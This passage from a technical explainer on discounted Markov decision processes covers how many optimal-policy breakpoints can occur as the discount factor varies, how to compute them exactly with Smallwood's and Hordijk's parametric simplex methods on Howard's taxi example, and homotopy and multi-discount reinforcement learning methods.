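### How many breakpoints have been shown to occur?

The circle of states gives n − 1 breakpoints, while the upper limit is exponential in n. Examples with more breakpoints come from the parametric shortest path problem. In this problem, each road on a map has length w₀ + λw₁, where w₀ and w₁ are fixed for that road and λ is the same for all roads. As λ rises, the shortest route between two given junctions can change.

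Patricia Carstensen proved that the number of changes on a map with N junctions can be as large as N^(Ω(log N)), meaning at least N^(c log N) for some positive constant c when N is large, according to *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025). This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of N but grows more slowly than an exponential function. In *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018), Gajjar and Radhakrishnan prove that the same kind of growth is possible even if no two roads cross. They start with a small map and repeatedly combine copies. Each round multiplies the number of junctions by a constant, but it multiplies the number of changes by a factor that grows with a chosen size n. After log n rounds, the number of junctions is only a power of n, while the number of changes is about n^(log n).

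These lengths vary linearly with λ, whereas discounting multiplies each reward by a power of γ that depends on when it arrives. One can nevertheless carry the result over to γ:

1. Make a separate copy of each junction for each number of roads already travelled, so that every road has a fixed starting time. The lengths can be chosen to be non-negative, so visiting a junction twice never helps, and N copies of each junction are enough.
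2. Divide each road into two steps, and set γ = 1/2 + δλ, where δ is a tiny positive number. Give the first step a reward of −w₀ + w₁/(2δ) and the second a reward of −w₁/δ. Discounted to the start of the road, they add up to exactly −(w₀ + λw₁), the negative of its length.
3. If the agent has already travelled t roads, multiply both rewards by 4ᵗ. The road starts at step 2t, so its discount and this factor combine to (2γ)²ᵗ = (1 + 2δλ)²ᵗ, which is close to 1 when δ is tiny.

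The total discounted reward of a route is then almost exactly the negative of its length. We pick one value of λ inside each interval on which the shortest length follows a single formula. At that value, any route with a different formula is longer by a positive margin, so a small enough δ keeps it from being optimal at the corresponding γ. The optimal policy therefore changes at least as often as the shortest route does. The MDP's number of states n is at most roughly N³, so the number of breakpoints is still n^(Ω(log n)), with a smaller constant in the exponent.

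This construction is artificial, since it puts all these breakpoints in a tiny range around γ = 1/2 and needs enormous rewards that almost cancel. But it disproves another conjecture in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the number of changes grows at most quadratically with the number of states. The thesis attaches rewards to states rather than actions, but adapting the construction to this requires only one extra step per road.

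Exponential growth is known for some related problems. The survey cites an example by Katta Murty in which a linear program with m variables needs 2^(m/2) different solutions as one parameter changes. A discounted MDP can be written as a linear program, but γ appears in the constraints in a particular way, so Murty's example does not automatically apply. Leerkes's thesis, *Finding New Asymptotic Bounds on the Minimal Optimal Strategy Sets*, studies MDPs in which a single parameter changes the transition probabilities and the aim is to reach a target. It proves that the number of policies needed can grow quadratically, and gives numerical evidence for a conjecture that the number can grow exponentially.

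Nobody appears to have proved that varying the discount factor can produce exponentially many breakpoints. Shortest paths with linear lengths cannot provide an example, because Dan Gusfield's upper bound on their number of breakpoints is N^(log N + O(1)), which grows more slowly than an exponential. Here O(1) stands for a bounded number. An exponential example would need a feature that these paths lack, such as random transitions.

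## How can every change be computed exactly?

In *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), Ronald Howard examined how sensitive an optimal policy is to the discount factor. One of the book's examples is a taxi driver who serves three towns and must choose in each one how to look for the next passenger.

The simplest method, solving the problem at one value of γ after another, can miss breakpoints. If the optimal policy at γ = 0.1 is no longer optimal at 0.2, there is a breakpoint in that range, and solving the problem again at 0.15 narrows it down. But finding the same policy at two neighbouring values does not rule out changes between them, because a policy can stop being optimal and later become optimal again. The shortest-path construction also has a huge number of breakpoints in a tiny range around γ = 1/2, and this search would probably miss most of them. To be sure of finding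 every breakpoint, one has to treat γ as an unknown and solve for it.

### Smallwood's procedure

Richard Smallwood did this in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*. Suppose two adjacent policies differ only in state s. Where they are equally good, switching from one to the other gains nothing, so the reduced cost is 0:

Δr + γ · ΔP (I − γP)⁻¹ r = 0

Here P and r belong to the current policy, Δr is the difference between the two immediate rewards in s, and ΔP is the difference between the two rows of transition probabilities.

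The equation contains the current policy's values, v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, as functions of γ. One can find them without inverting a table of symbols. With n states, write the determinant of I − γP as 1 + c₁γ + … + cₙγⁿ. Then

v = (w₀ + w₁γ + … + wₙ₋₁γⁿ⁻¹) / det(I − γP)

where w₀ = r and each later column is wₖ = Pwₖ₋₁ + cₖr. To check this, multiply the numerator by I − γP. The coefficient of γᵏ becomes wₖ − Pwₖ₋₁, which is cₖr, as it should be. The list stops at wₙ₋₁ because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, a standard result about matrices, makes wₙ equal to 0.

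For action C in the fork, r is the column (0, 4) and the determinant is 1 − γ, so c₁ = −1. This gives w₀ = (0, 4) and w₁ = (4, 4) − (0, 4) = (4, 0). The value of the start is therefore 4γ/(1 − γ), as before. According to Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues, setting up the indifference equation takes about n³ additions and multiplications.

To map a range of discount factors, one starts with a policy that is optimal at one end and solves the indifference equation for every adjacent policy. The first region ends at the nearest solution where another policy becomes optimal. One then switches to that policy and repeats the calculation. Hordijk and colleagues point out that Smallwood's range can begin at γ = 0 but has to end at a fixed discount factor below 1. The procedure therefore cannot establish which policy stays optimal all the way to γ = 1.

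Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use the same equation to infer an agent's discount factor. They need only the ranges in which one observed policy is optimal, not a map of all the regions. Their algorithm collects the indifference points between this policy and all adjacent ones, sorts them, and tests whether the policy is optimal at the midpoint of each gap. A single policy usually leaves a wide range of possible discount factors, so in their simulations an agent with γ = 0.9 faced 20 MDPs in a row with different rewards and transitions, and the algorithm intersected the ranges. With 50 states and 7 actions, this narrowed γ to between 0.87 and 0.91. With 100 states and 10 actions, both ends of the range rounded to 0.90.

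### A linear program with an unknown interest rate

Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg use linear programming to cover the whole range of discount factors up to γ = 1. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations or inequalities. Their method starts from a linear program that d'Epenoux introduced in 1960 for a fixed discount factor.

Imagine one run of the process from each state, and let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, added up over these runs. One run begins in state j, and every other visit to j comes from a move into it one step earlier. So for each state j,

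Σ x(j, a) = 1 + γ Σ P(j | s, a) x(s, a)

The first sum is over the actions available in j, and the second is over all state-action pairs. The aim is to choose nonnegative x(s, a) that maximise the total discounted reward, Σ r(s, a) x(s, a).

The linear program has one equation for each state. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, works with solutions that have no more nonzero variables than equations. Here, such a solution uses exactly one action in each state, so it represents a policy. The method improves the solution by pivots, each of which replaces one variable with another. A pivot therefore changes the action in one state, which gives an adjacent policy.

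If we replace γ by 1/(1 + ρ) and multiply the equations by 1 + ρ, every coefficient becomes a constant or a linear function of ρ. Hordijk and colleagues then run the simplex method without choosing a number for ρ. The method stores its equations in a table, the tableau, with a row for each state, a column for each state–action pair and an extra row for the reduced costs. Because ρ remains a variable, the entries are ratios of polynomials in ρ instead of numbers.

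All the entries have the same denominator, so the tableau only has to store numerators and one common denominator d. In a pivot, let t be the numerator where the entering column meets the row of the state that changes its action. An entry p outside that row and column becomes

(p·t − q·u) / d

where q is the entry in the pivot row above or below p, and u is the entry in the pivot column to the left or right of p. The division by d always leaves a polynomial, and t becomes the new common denominator. Without this division, the degrees would keep growing from pivot to pivot. With it, no numerator has a degree above n, except in the row of reduced costs, where the degree can reach n + 1.

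Hordijk and colleagues credit the idea of running the simplex method on such functions to Charnes and Cooper, who pointed out the possibility in 1961, and to Jeroslow. Jeroslow's *Asymptotic linear programming* (1973) deals with programs in which every coefficient is a ratio of polynomials in a single parameter.

For an MDP, the procedure runs from extreme impatience to extreme patience:

1. Begin at a very large ρ with the myopic policy, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Setting up its tableau takes n pivots.
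2. For every action not in use, look for roots of its reduced cost between 0 and the current ρ. The largest root over all these actions is the next breakpoint.
3. Bring the action with that root into the policy with one pivot, and set ρ to the breakpoint.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no roots are left above ρ = 0.

### The fork

In the fork, the agent has a choice only at the start. When ρ is very large, the best action is A, which gives an immediate reward of 6. Relative to A, the reduced cost is (3 − 3ρ)/ρ for B and (4 − 6ρ)/ρ for C. B's reduced cost is zero at ρ = 1, and C's is zero at ρ = 2/3. As ρ falls, it reaches 1 first, so the agent switches to B.

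Relative to B, the reduced cost of C is (1 − 3ρ)/ρ, which is zero at ρ = 1/3, so the agent switches to C there. Relative to C, the reduced costs of A and B have no roots between 0 and 1/3, so the procedure ends. The breakpoints are ρ = 1 and ρ = 1/3, or γ = 1/2 and γ = 3/4. A and C are equally good at ρ = 2/3, but the procedure finds no breakpoint there because the policy is already B and it no longer compares A with C.

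### Howard's taxi driver

After dropping off a passenger, the driver can cruise the streets, queue at the nearest taxi stand or wait for a radio call. Town 2 has no radio service. *MDP* (Bricker, 2001) gives the data for all three actions. Each profit in the table is an average over the possible destinations. For example, cruising in town 1 brings a profit of 10, 4 or 8, depending on whether the trip ends in town 1, 2 or 3. The average is 10/2 + 4/4 + 8/4 = 8.

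| Town | Action | Expected profit | Trip ends in town 1 | in town 2 | in town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cruise | 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | Stand | 2.75 | 1/16 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | Radio | 4.25 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| 2 | Cruise | 16 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Stand | 15 | 1/16 | 7/8 | 1/16 |
| 3 | Cruise | 7 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Stand | 4 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | Radio | 4.5 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |

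Cruising brings the highest immediate profit in every town. But passengers at the stands mostly want to go to town 2, where fares are by far the highest. The driver must therefore decide how much profit to give up now for a better chance of being in town 2 next.

Hordijk and colleagues leave out the radio calls. This does not change the breakpoints, because the reduced cost of waiting for a call is negative under the optimal policy at every γ.

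The myopic policy is to cruise everywhere, and three pivots set up its tableau. In the first of them, cruising in town 1 enters and the pivot entry is 1/2 + ρ. In town 2's row, the entry for the stand in town 1 is −3/4 at the beginning. The old denominator is 1, so the pivot rule gives

(−3/4)(1/2 + ρ) − (15/16 + ρ)(−1/4) = −9/64 − ρ/2

After all three pivots, the common denominator is ρ³ + 2ρ² + 15ρ/16.

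The next table shows the rest of the calculation. Each row gives, for one policy, the values of ρ at which using the stand in one more town would become worthwhile if the driver changed nothing else. Since ρ is falling, the largest value in a row is the next breakpoint.

| Current policy | Stand in town 1 | Stand in town 2 | Stand in town 3 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise everywhere | Never | 6.19 | 0.23 | Town 2 |
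| Stand in town 2 only | 0.32 | In use | 0.91 | Town 3 |
| Stand in towns 2 and 3 | 0.27 | In use | In use | Town 1 |
| Stand everywhere | In use | In use | In use | None |

So as the discount factor rises, the driver should switch from cruising to the stand in town 2 at about 0.14 (ρ ≈ 6.19; Hordijk and colleagues print 6.18), in town 3 at about 0.52 (ρ ≈ 0.91) and in town 1 at about 0.79 (ρ ≈ 0.27). The driver never goes back to cruising.

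The order matches the size of the immediate sacrifice, which is 1 in town 2, 3 in town 3 and 5.25 in town 1. But each change also affects the later ones. If the driver cruises everywhere, using the stand in town 3 only becomes worthwhile at ρ = 0.23. Once the driver uses the stand in town 2, it becomes worthwhile much earlier, at 0.91, because reaching town 2 is now worth more. Seven out of eight passengers at the town 2 stand want a trip within the town, so a driver who gets there can expect to stay for many fares.

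The change in town 3 has a smaller, opposite effect, delaying the change in town 1 from ρ = 0.32 to ρ = 0.27. Cruising in town 1 takes the driver to town 3 more often than queueing at the stand does, and ending up in town 3 is less of a disadvantage once the driver chooses a better action there.

### Checking the first breakpoint by hand

The taxi driver's first breakpoint needs only a few lines of algebra. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the towns' values when the driver cruises everywhere. Using the stand once in town 2 loses 1 immediately and changes the destination probabilities by −7/16, +14/16 and −7/16. The reduced cost is therefore

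−1 + (7/16)γD, where D = 2v₂ − v₁ − v₃

The Bellman equations for cruising are:

v₁ = 8 + γ(v₁/2 + v₂/4 + v₃/4)

v₂ = 16 + γ(v₁/2 + v₃/2)

v₃ = 7 + γ(v₁/4 + v₂/4 + v₃/2)

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the other two gives D = 17 − γD/4, so D = 68/(4 + γ). The reduced cost is 0 when 476γ = 16(4 + γ), and hence

γ = 16/115 ≈ 0.139, or ρ = 99/16 = 6.1875

### Sturm's theorem and the other two breakpoints

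The other two breakpoints are roots of quadratics. Once the driver uses the stand in town 2, the reduced cost of using the one in town 3 has the same sign as 129 + 32ρ − 192ρ². After that change, the reduced cost for town 1 has the same sign as 379 − 1056ρ − 1344ρ². The usual formula for quadratics gives the exact breakpoints:

ρ = (2 + √391)/24 ≈ 0.907 and ρ = (√12315 − 66)/168 ≈ 0.268

In larger MDPs, the polynomials can have a much higher degree, and from degree 5 on there is no general formula of this kind. One can still represent a root exactly by giving the polynomial and an interval that contains only that root. Hordijk and colleagues find such intervals with Sturm's theorem, a 19th-century result for counting the real roots of a polynomial in an interval.

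To apply it to a polynomial g₀, let g₁ be its derivative. Divide g₀ by g₁ and let g₂ be the remainder with its sign reversed. Then divide g₁ by g₂ in the same way to get g₃, and continue until the remainder is 0. At any number ρ, count how often the sign changes along the list g₀(ρ), g₁(ρ), g₂(ρ), …, ignoring zeros. If g₀ is not 0 at a or b, the number of different roots between a and b is the count at a minus the count at b.

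For the second breakpoint, we can take g₀ = 192ρ² − 32ρ − 129. Then g₁ = 384ρ − 32 and g₂ = 391/3. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 6.19 and repeatedly halves it.

| ρ | g₀ | g₁ | g₂ | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | − | − | + | 1 |
| 0.77 | − | + | + | 1 |
| 1.55 | + | + | + | 0 |
| 3.09 | + | + | + | 0 |
| 6.19 | + | + | + | 0 |

The counts at 0 and 6.19 differ by 1, so there is one root between them. The counts at 3.09 and 6.19 are equal, so the root is in the lower half of the interval. Two more halvings place it between 0.77 and 1.55. In total, 13 halvings reduce the interval's length to below 0.001. When a polynomial has several roots, the search must check the upper half first, because the next breakpoint is the largest root.

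The search rarely needs to locate the roots of every reduced cost this precisely. Once it has found the root at 0.91 for town 3, it only needs to check whether the reduced cost for town 1 has a root between 0.91 and 6.19. One application of Sturm's theorem shows that it has none. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues mention faster modern methods, which use Descartes' rule of signs instead and combine the halving with Newton's method.

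The polynomials in the tableau contain factors that one can remove first. In the final tableau of Hordijk and colleagues, the numerator of the reduced cost for cruising in town 1 is

(379ρ − 677ρ² − 2400ρ³ − 1344ρ⁴)/256 = ρ(1 + ρ)(379 − 1056ρ − 1344ρ²)/256

The tableau uses the opposite sign convention, so a positive entry there means cruising would lose money. Removing the positive factors ρ and 1 + ρ lowers the polynomial's degree from n + 1 = 4 to n − 1 = 2. Allamigeon and colleagues proved that, in general, the degree for adjacent policies is at most n − 1. Removing these factors also makes the polynomial nonzero at ρ = 0, as Sturm's theorem requires when 0 is an end of the interval.

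### Comparison with other solutions of the taxi problem

Bricker solves the taxi problem, with radio calls included, for γ = 5/6 (about 0.833). This is above the last breakpoint, 0.79, and the optimal policy is, as expected, to use the stand in every town. The values of the three towns are then 68.37, 81.91 and 69.56. Cruising once in town 1 would reduce its value by only about 0.33, which is consistent with the breakpoint being close.

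Howard originally posed the problem as maximising average profit per trip, without discounting. Bricker's solution to this version is again to use the stand everywhere, which earns an average of 13.34. The tableau gives the same number, since ρ times the value of each town approaches 1588/119, or about 13.34, as ρ approaches 0. Cruising everywhere earns only 9.20 per trip on average, and cruising only in town 1 earns 13.15.

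But the model counts every trip as one step, however long it takes. Bricker adds waiting and driving times to the example. In town 1, a trip takes 32.5 minutes on average if the driver cruises and 41.25 minutes if the driver uses the stand, including the wait for a passenger. Cruising in town 1 and using the stands in the other two towns earns slightly more per minute than using the stand everywhere (0.3594 against 0.3583). So even a perfectly patient driver who cared about income per minute would not make the last of the three changes.

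### When several actions tie at a breakpoint

At each of the taxi driver's breakpoints, exactly one new action becomes as good as the current one. In other MDPs, several can do so at the same breakpoint. In the MDP with two copies of the fork, for example, the agent should change from B to C at both starts when ρ = 1/3. Each pivot changes the action at only one start, so the method needs two pivots at that ρ.

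Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues credit Smallwood with the theorem that neighbouring optimal policies differ in only one state. Their version allows consecutive breakpoints to coincide. The example shows that this is necessary, because optimal policies on neighbouring intervals of positive length can differ in many states.

Hordijk and colleagues do not discuss ties, and a program that follows their steps literally can return the wrong policy when one occurs. If action A in the fork paid 12 instead of 6, all three actions would be worth 12 at ρ = 1/3, with A best above this point and C best below it. Relative to A, both B and C have a reduced cost with a root at 1/3, so the program may bring in B first. If rounding has left its estimate of the breakpoint slightly below 1/3, it then searches for roots between 0 and that estimate. The reduced cost of C relative to B is positive throughout this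 range, so it has no root there. A program that only looks for roots would therefore report B as optimal for every smaller ρ, although C is better.

A tie between immediate rewards can cause the same error at the start. If A paid 3, then A and B would be equally good for a myopic agent, and the program might start with A. The reduced cost of B would be 3/ρ, which has no root because it is positive at every ρ.

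Conversely, some roots do not require a change. For example, the reduced cost of the project that pays −1, 4 and −4 touches 0 at ρ = 1 without becoming positive. Sturm's theorem counts this as an ordinary root, so the program would bring in a project that loses money at slightly smaller ρ.

All these cases can be handled by checking the signs of the reduced costs just below the breakpoint. If the breakpoint is g, we substitute ρ = g − ε and expand each reduced cost in powers of ε. For every small enough ε > 0, the reduced cost has the same sign as its first nonzero coefficient, and an action enters the policy only if this sign is positive. The procedure starts with the same calculation at γ = ε, which compares rewards step by step when the immediate ones tie.

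This rule prevents the method from cycling among tied policies. Each pivot leads to a policy that is better throughout some short interval below g, so no policy can recur, and the pivots at g must end because there are finitely many policies. The policies visited all tie at g itself, because each entering action has a reduced cost of 0 there. Hordijk and colleagues use the same kind of ordering at ρ = 0 when they want only the final policy and not the breakpoints.

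### How much work does it take?

Suppose an MDP has n states and m state–action pairs. The tableau has about mn entries, and updating each one requires multiplying and dividing polynomials of degree about n, which takes about n² operations. Hordijk and colleagues therefore estimate that a pivot takes about mn³ operations, and that the n pivots that set up the myopic policy take about mn⁴. The search for the next root adds about mn² operations each time it halves the interval.

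Hordijk and colleagues also consider a larger example from Howard, in which an owner decides when to replace a car. Its tableau has 40 rows and 800 columns, and each of the 32,000 entries is a polynomial of degree 40, so there are about 1.3 million coefficients in total. By the formula above, one pivot takes on the order of 50 million operations. In 1985, they thought a mainframe could presumably handle this, but they recommended methods that use the problem's special structure. The estimates count every addition or multiplication as one operation, but if a program works with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, the numbers get longer as n grows and each operation takes more time.

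Their estimate is lower for Smallwood's procedure than for the parametric simplex method. In each region, Smallwood's procedure takes about n³ operations to find the current policy's values and another mn² for each halving in the search for roots. It has no tableau to update, so it avoids the mn³ term. For the car problem, with 20 halvings, this comes to about 26 million operations per region, compared with about 77 million for the parametric simplex method. These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors. By this count, the newer parametric simplex method is slower per region, but it has the advantage of continuing all the way to ρ = 0.

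Neither method can be fast on every MDP, because each breakpoint requires at least one step. The shortest-path construction produces n^(Ω(log n)) breakpoints, so listing them takes longer than any fixed power of n. For large problems, one may therefore prefer to follow the optimal policy approximately as γ changes, without computing any polynomials.

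## How do homotopy methods follow the optimal policy as the discount factor moves?

A homotopy method, also called a continuation method, solves an easy version of a problem and follows the solution as a parameter gradually turns the problem into the hard version. For an MDP, the natural parameter is the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. One can then raise γ in small steps and update the policy after each.

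### Restarting policy iteration

The usual algorithm for each step is policy iteration, from Howard's 1960 book. Each round solves (I − γP)v = r for the current policy's values and then computes the reduced cost of every action. In each state, it switches to the action with the highest reduced cost. It stops when no reduced cost is positive.

A continuation method starts policy iteration at each new γ from the policy that was optimal at the previous γ. If there is no breakpoint between the two values, the old policy is still optimal, and one round of policy iteration confirms this.

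For Howard's taxi driver without radio calls, finding the optimal policy at γ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 takes 21 rounds in total if we start from "cruise everywhere" each time. It takes 12 if we start from the optimal policy for the previous value, with one round for each of the nine values and one more for each of the three breakpoints. If we only want the policy at γ = 0.9, solving for the smaller values first is unnecessary, since going there directly takes 3 rounds.

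The starting point matters more for successive approximation, which begins with a guess of the values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this method is very slow when γ is close to 1, because each repetition only multiplies the bound on the error by γ. Starting with a tenth of the error saves about 22 repetitions at γ = 0.9 and about 229 at γ = 0.99.

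*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) uses continuation for robust MDPs, in which an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a given set. Its algorithm solves the problem for an increasing sequence of discount factors, starting each time from the previous policy because optimal policies at neighbouring values are probably similar. A different starting policy is not generally guaranteed to save much computation. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs MDPs with n states on which policy iteration needs at least on the order of n² rounds when γ is close enough to 1, and an alternative starting policy considered in the paper saves only one round.

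### What a grid can miss

The contract that pays 2, then costs 9, then pays 9 is worth 0.56 at both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. On a grid with only these two values, policy iteration at the second value confirms the policy from the first in one round, so the grid does not reveal that rejecting the contract is better between 1/3 and 2/3.

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example. Going left gives a reward of 10 immediately, and going right gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The value of going right is 50γ − 50γ², which is 8 at both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, so left is better at both. Right is better between about 0.276 and 0.724. Their table lists values at steps of 0.1 in γ, which shows both changes but locates each only to within 0.1.

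A bound on how fast the values change can ensure that no breakpoint is missed. The slope of the contract's value always lies between −9 and 9, and at γ = 0.2 accepting is better by 0.56. The best choice therefore cannot change before γ = 0.2 + 0.56/9, or about 0.262. The same calculation at 0.262 guarantees no change before about 0.291. Repeating it gives shorter and shorter steps, and γ approaches the breakpoint at 1/3 without reaching it. Getting past the breakpoint requires solving for the root, which the parametric simplex method does from the start.

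In a general MDP whose rewards have absolute value at most M, the slope of a policy's value can be as large as M/(1 − γ)², so the guaranteed steps can become very short near γ = 1.

### Smoothing the jump

Path-following methods work best on smooth curves. If we allow random choices, the optimal probability of B in the fork is 0 below γ = 1/2 and 1 just above it. At exactly 1/2, any split of probability between A and B is optimal. The graph of B's optimal probability against γ is therefore connected, but it has a vertical section and square corners.

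We can round the corners by making the agent choose each action with probability proportional to

exp(Q/τ)

where Q is the action's value (the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state) and τ > 0 is a number called the temperature. This is the softmax rule. At a high temperature the choice is almost random, and at a low one the agent nearly always takes the best action.

In the fork, the odds of B against A are

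exp((3/(1 − γ) − 6)/τ)

The odds of choosing B over A are even at γ = 1/2 for every τ. They reach 9:1 when B is worth τ ln 9 more than A, which is about 0.22 at τ = 0.1. This happens when 3/(1 − γ) = 6.22, or γ ≈ 0.518. The odds are 1:9 when 3/(1 − γ) = 5.78, or γ ≈ 0.481. The agent therefore moves from mostly A to mostly B as γ rises by about 0.037. In this range, it chooses C less than once in a hundred million times.

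| τ | Odds of B against A are 1:9 at γ = | 9:1 at γ = | Odds at γ = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.634 | 1.13 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.481 | 0.518 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.502 | about 208,000 to 1 |

As τ approaches 0, the odds go to 0 at every fixed γ below 1/2 and to infinity at every fixed γ between 1/2 and 1, so the jump at γ = 1/2 returns.

For small τ, the width of the transition is approximately 2τ ln 9 divided by the difference between the two values' slopes where they cross. This difference is 12 at the first breakpoint and 16 at the second, so at τ = 0.1 the change from B to C spans a range of about 0.027 in γ. The formula fails if the curves touch without crossing, because their slopes are then equal. For example, at τ = 0.1 the odds of choosing the project that pays −1, 4 and −4 over doing nothing are above 1:9 from γ = 0.27 to 0.73.

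In larger MDPs, the value of an action also depends on later choices, which need smoothing too. A standard way is to replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth function:

v(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

The sum is over the actions available in s. This equation has exactly one solution v for each γ, and the solution changes smoothly. If P is the transition table under the softmax policy, differentiating the equation gives the slope

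dv/dγ = (I − γP)⁻¹Pv

A predictor-corrector method uses this slope to follow the solution:

1. Predict the values at the next γ by moving along the slope.
2. Correct the prediction with Newton's method, applied to the smooth Bellman equation at the new γ.
3. If the correction is large or fails, go back and take a shorter step.

Extrapolating the values works better than extrapolating the probabilities. In the fork at τ = 0.1, the probability of B is 0.09 at γ = 0.48 and 0.92 at γ = 0.52. Extrapolating the probability linearly from γ = 0.48 predicts only 0.46 at γ = 0.52, while extrapolating B's value linearly and then applying the softmax rule predicts 0.89. At τ = 0.01, the probability is almost flat at γ = 0.48, so extrapolating it would predict almost no change.

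The smoothing can also raise the values above the true optimal ones, by up to τ ln k/(1 − γ) with k actions per state. For three actions and τ = 0.1, this bound is about 1.1 at γ = 0.9 and 11 at γ = 0.99, so τ has to fall as γ rises to keep the error small. The smoothed policy changes steeply near the optimal policy's breakpoints but has none of its own, so finding their exact values of γ still requires solving for the roots of the comparison polynomials.

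### Games with several players

Economists use homotopy methods for stochastic games, in which several players' actions jointly determine the rewards and the next state. A solution is an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method*, Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2010) suggest γ = 0 as one possible starting point. Future rewards then have no weight, so the game splits into a separate one-shot game for each state.

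Unlike a smoothed MDP, a game can have several solutions at the same parameter value, and the path of solutions can bend backwards. A method that only raised the parameter would get stuck at such a bend. The homotopy method therefore measures progress by distance along the path and lets the parameter fall when necessary. In one example, Borkovsky and colleagues study two firms that become more efficient by making sales but can forget what they have learned. They keep γ fixed at about 0.95, vary the rate of forgetting, and find up to nine equilibria for the same parameter values.

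The solutions form smooth paths if the equations are differentiable and their matrix of derivatives has full rank everywhere along them, but some of these paths can be closed loops that the method never reaches from its starting point. A computer also takes steps of finite length, so it can jump from one path to another nearby. If this seems to have happened, Borkovsky and colleagues recommend higher precision or shorter steps.

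Other methods keep γ fixed and vary something else. The guide *Computing QRE for multiple lambdas* describes how the software sGameSolver can follow softmax equilibria as players' choices become more precise, which corresponds to lowering τ. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) add logarithmic penalties to an older homotopy method to keep the path smooth. Their method converges to an equilibrium in every finite discounted stochastic game. These methods find equilibria at a chosen γ, so they don't show where the equilibrium changes as γ varies.

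### Raising γ to stabilise a system

Methods that raise γ have strong guarantees for the linear quadratic regulator, a problem with continuous actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. The controller should keep the state close to 0. If the system is unstable, a poor controller can have an infinite cost, so an algorithm that improves controllers step by step has no usable starting point. Discounting provides one, because even doing nothing has a finite cost when γ is small enough.

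In *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz call their version discount annealing. It improves the controller at the current γ by gradient descent, then uses binary search to find a larger γ at which the same controller's cost is between 2.5 and 8 times as high, and repeats both steps until γ = 1. They prove that the method finds a nearly optimal, stabilising controller using at most polynomially many cost and gradient evaluations in the relevant properties of the system. They also show that solving one heavily discounted problem is not enough, since its optimal controller can leave the real system unstable.

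Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, extend discount annealing to find a single controller that stabilises several systems. This is useful when engineers train a controller on many simulated variants of a robot. Their convergence analysis requires the variants to be very similar.

These results depend on the optimal controller changing continuously with γ. Chen and Agazzi (2021) use this continuity in *A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* to prove that gradually raising γ leads to the best undiscounted controller, even for a class of nonlinear controllers on which gradient descent at a fixed γ can get stuck. They warn that in games like chess or Go, the optimal policy may not change continuously with γ.

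In a finite MDP the optimal policy jumps as the discount factor moves, and starting from the old policy can then slow gradient methods down. Suppose the agent in the fork has a softmax policy with an adjustable score for each action, and training at γ = 0.4 has lowered the probability of B to 0.001, with A taking the rest. If we raise γ to 0.6, B becomes the best action, but the gradient for its score is only about 0.0015, compared with about 0.33 if the agent started with equal probabilities for all three actions.

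### Reinforcement learning with changing or multiple discount factors

Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, tested a schedule that raises γ linearly from 0.80 to 0.99 during training. They compared it with a fixed γ, using double deep Q-learning for both, over 300 episodes and 10 random seeds. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the schedule scored about 6% higher over the whole run. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, there was almost no difference. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the schedule did much worse, needing about 222 steps per episode against 126 for the fixed γ.

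The paper's own method learns action values for several discount factors in parallel and mixes them when choosing an action. It gives shorter horizons more weight the less clearly one action stands out. It had the best average score on all three tasks, 8.5% better than the fixed γ on Acrobot and 7.0% better on MountainCar.

Samiei and colleagues learn values for ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1 and train a separate component to weight them. They tested this on three grid-world tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and reaching a large reward before it disappears and then collecting smaller ones. The best fixed horizon was 16 to 32 steps on the first task and 128 on the third. The mixture did about as well as the best single discount factors without anyone having to choose one, with returns between 36 and 40 out of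 40 on each task. But in five of the runs on the third task, it gave more weight to discount factors that perform poorly.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) learns values for a fixed set of discount factors because a weighted sum of these values approximates the value under other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience declines with delay.

Mixed values generally do not correspond to any single γ. In the fork, A is best at γ = 0.3 and C at γ = 0.9. Weighting these two sets of values by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 6 for A, 9.43 for B and 8.57 for C. The agent therefore chooses B, which is optimal at neither γ, though it is optimal for γ between 1/2 and 3/4. But mixing cannot recover every policy that a grid misses. An agent that learned the value of the contract only at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8 would accept it under any weights.

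## How close to 1 can the last change lie?

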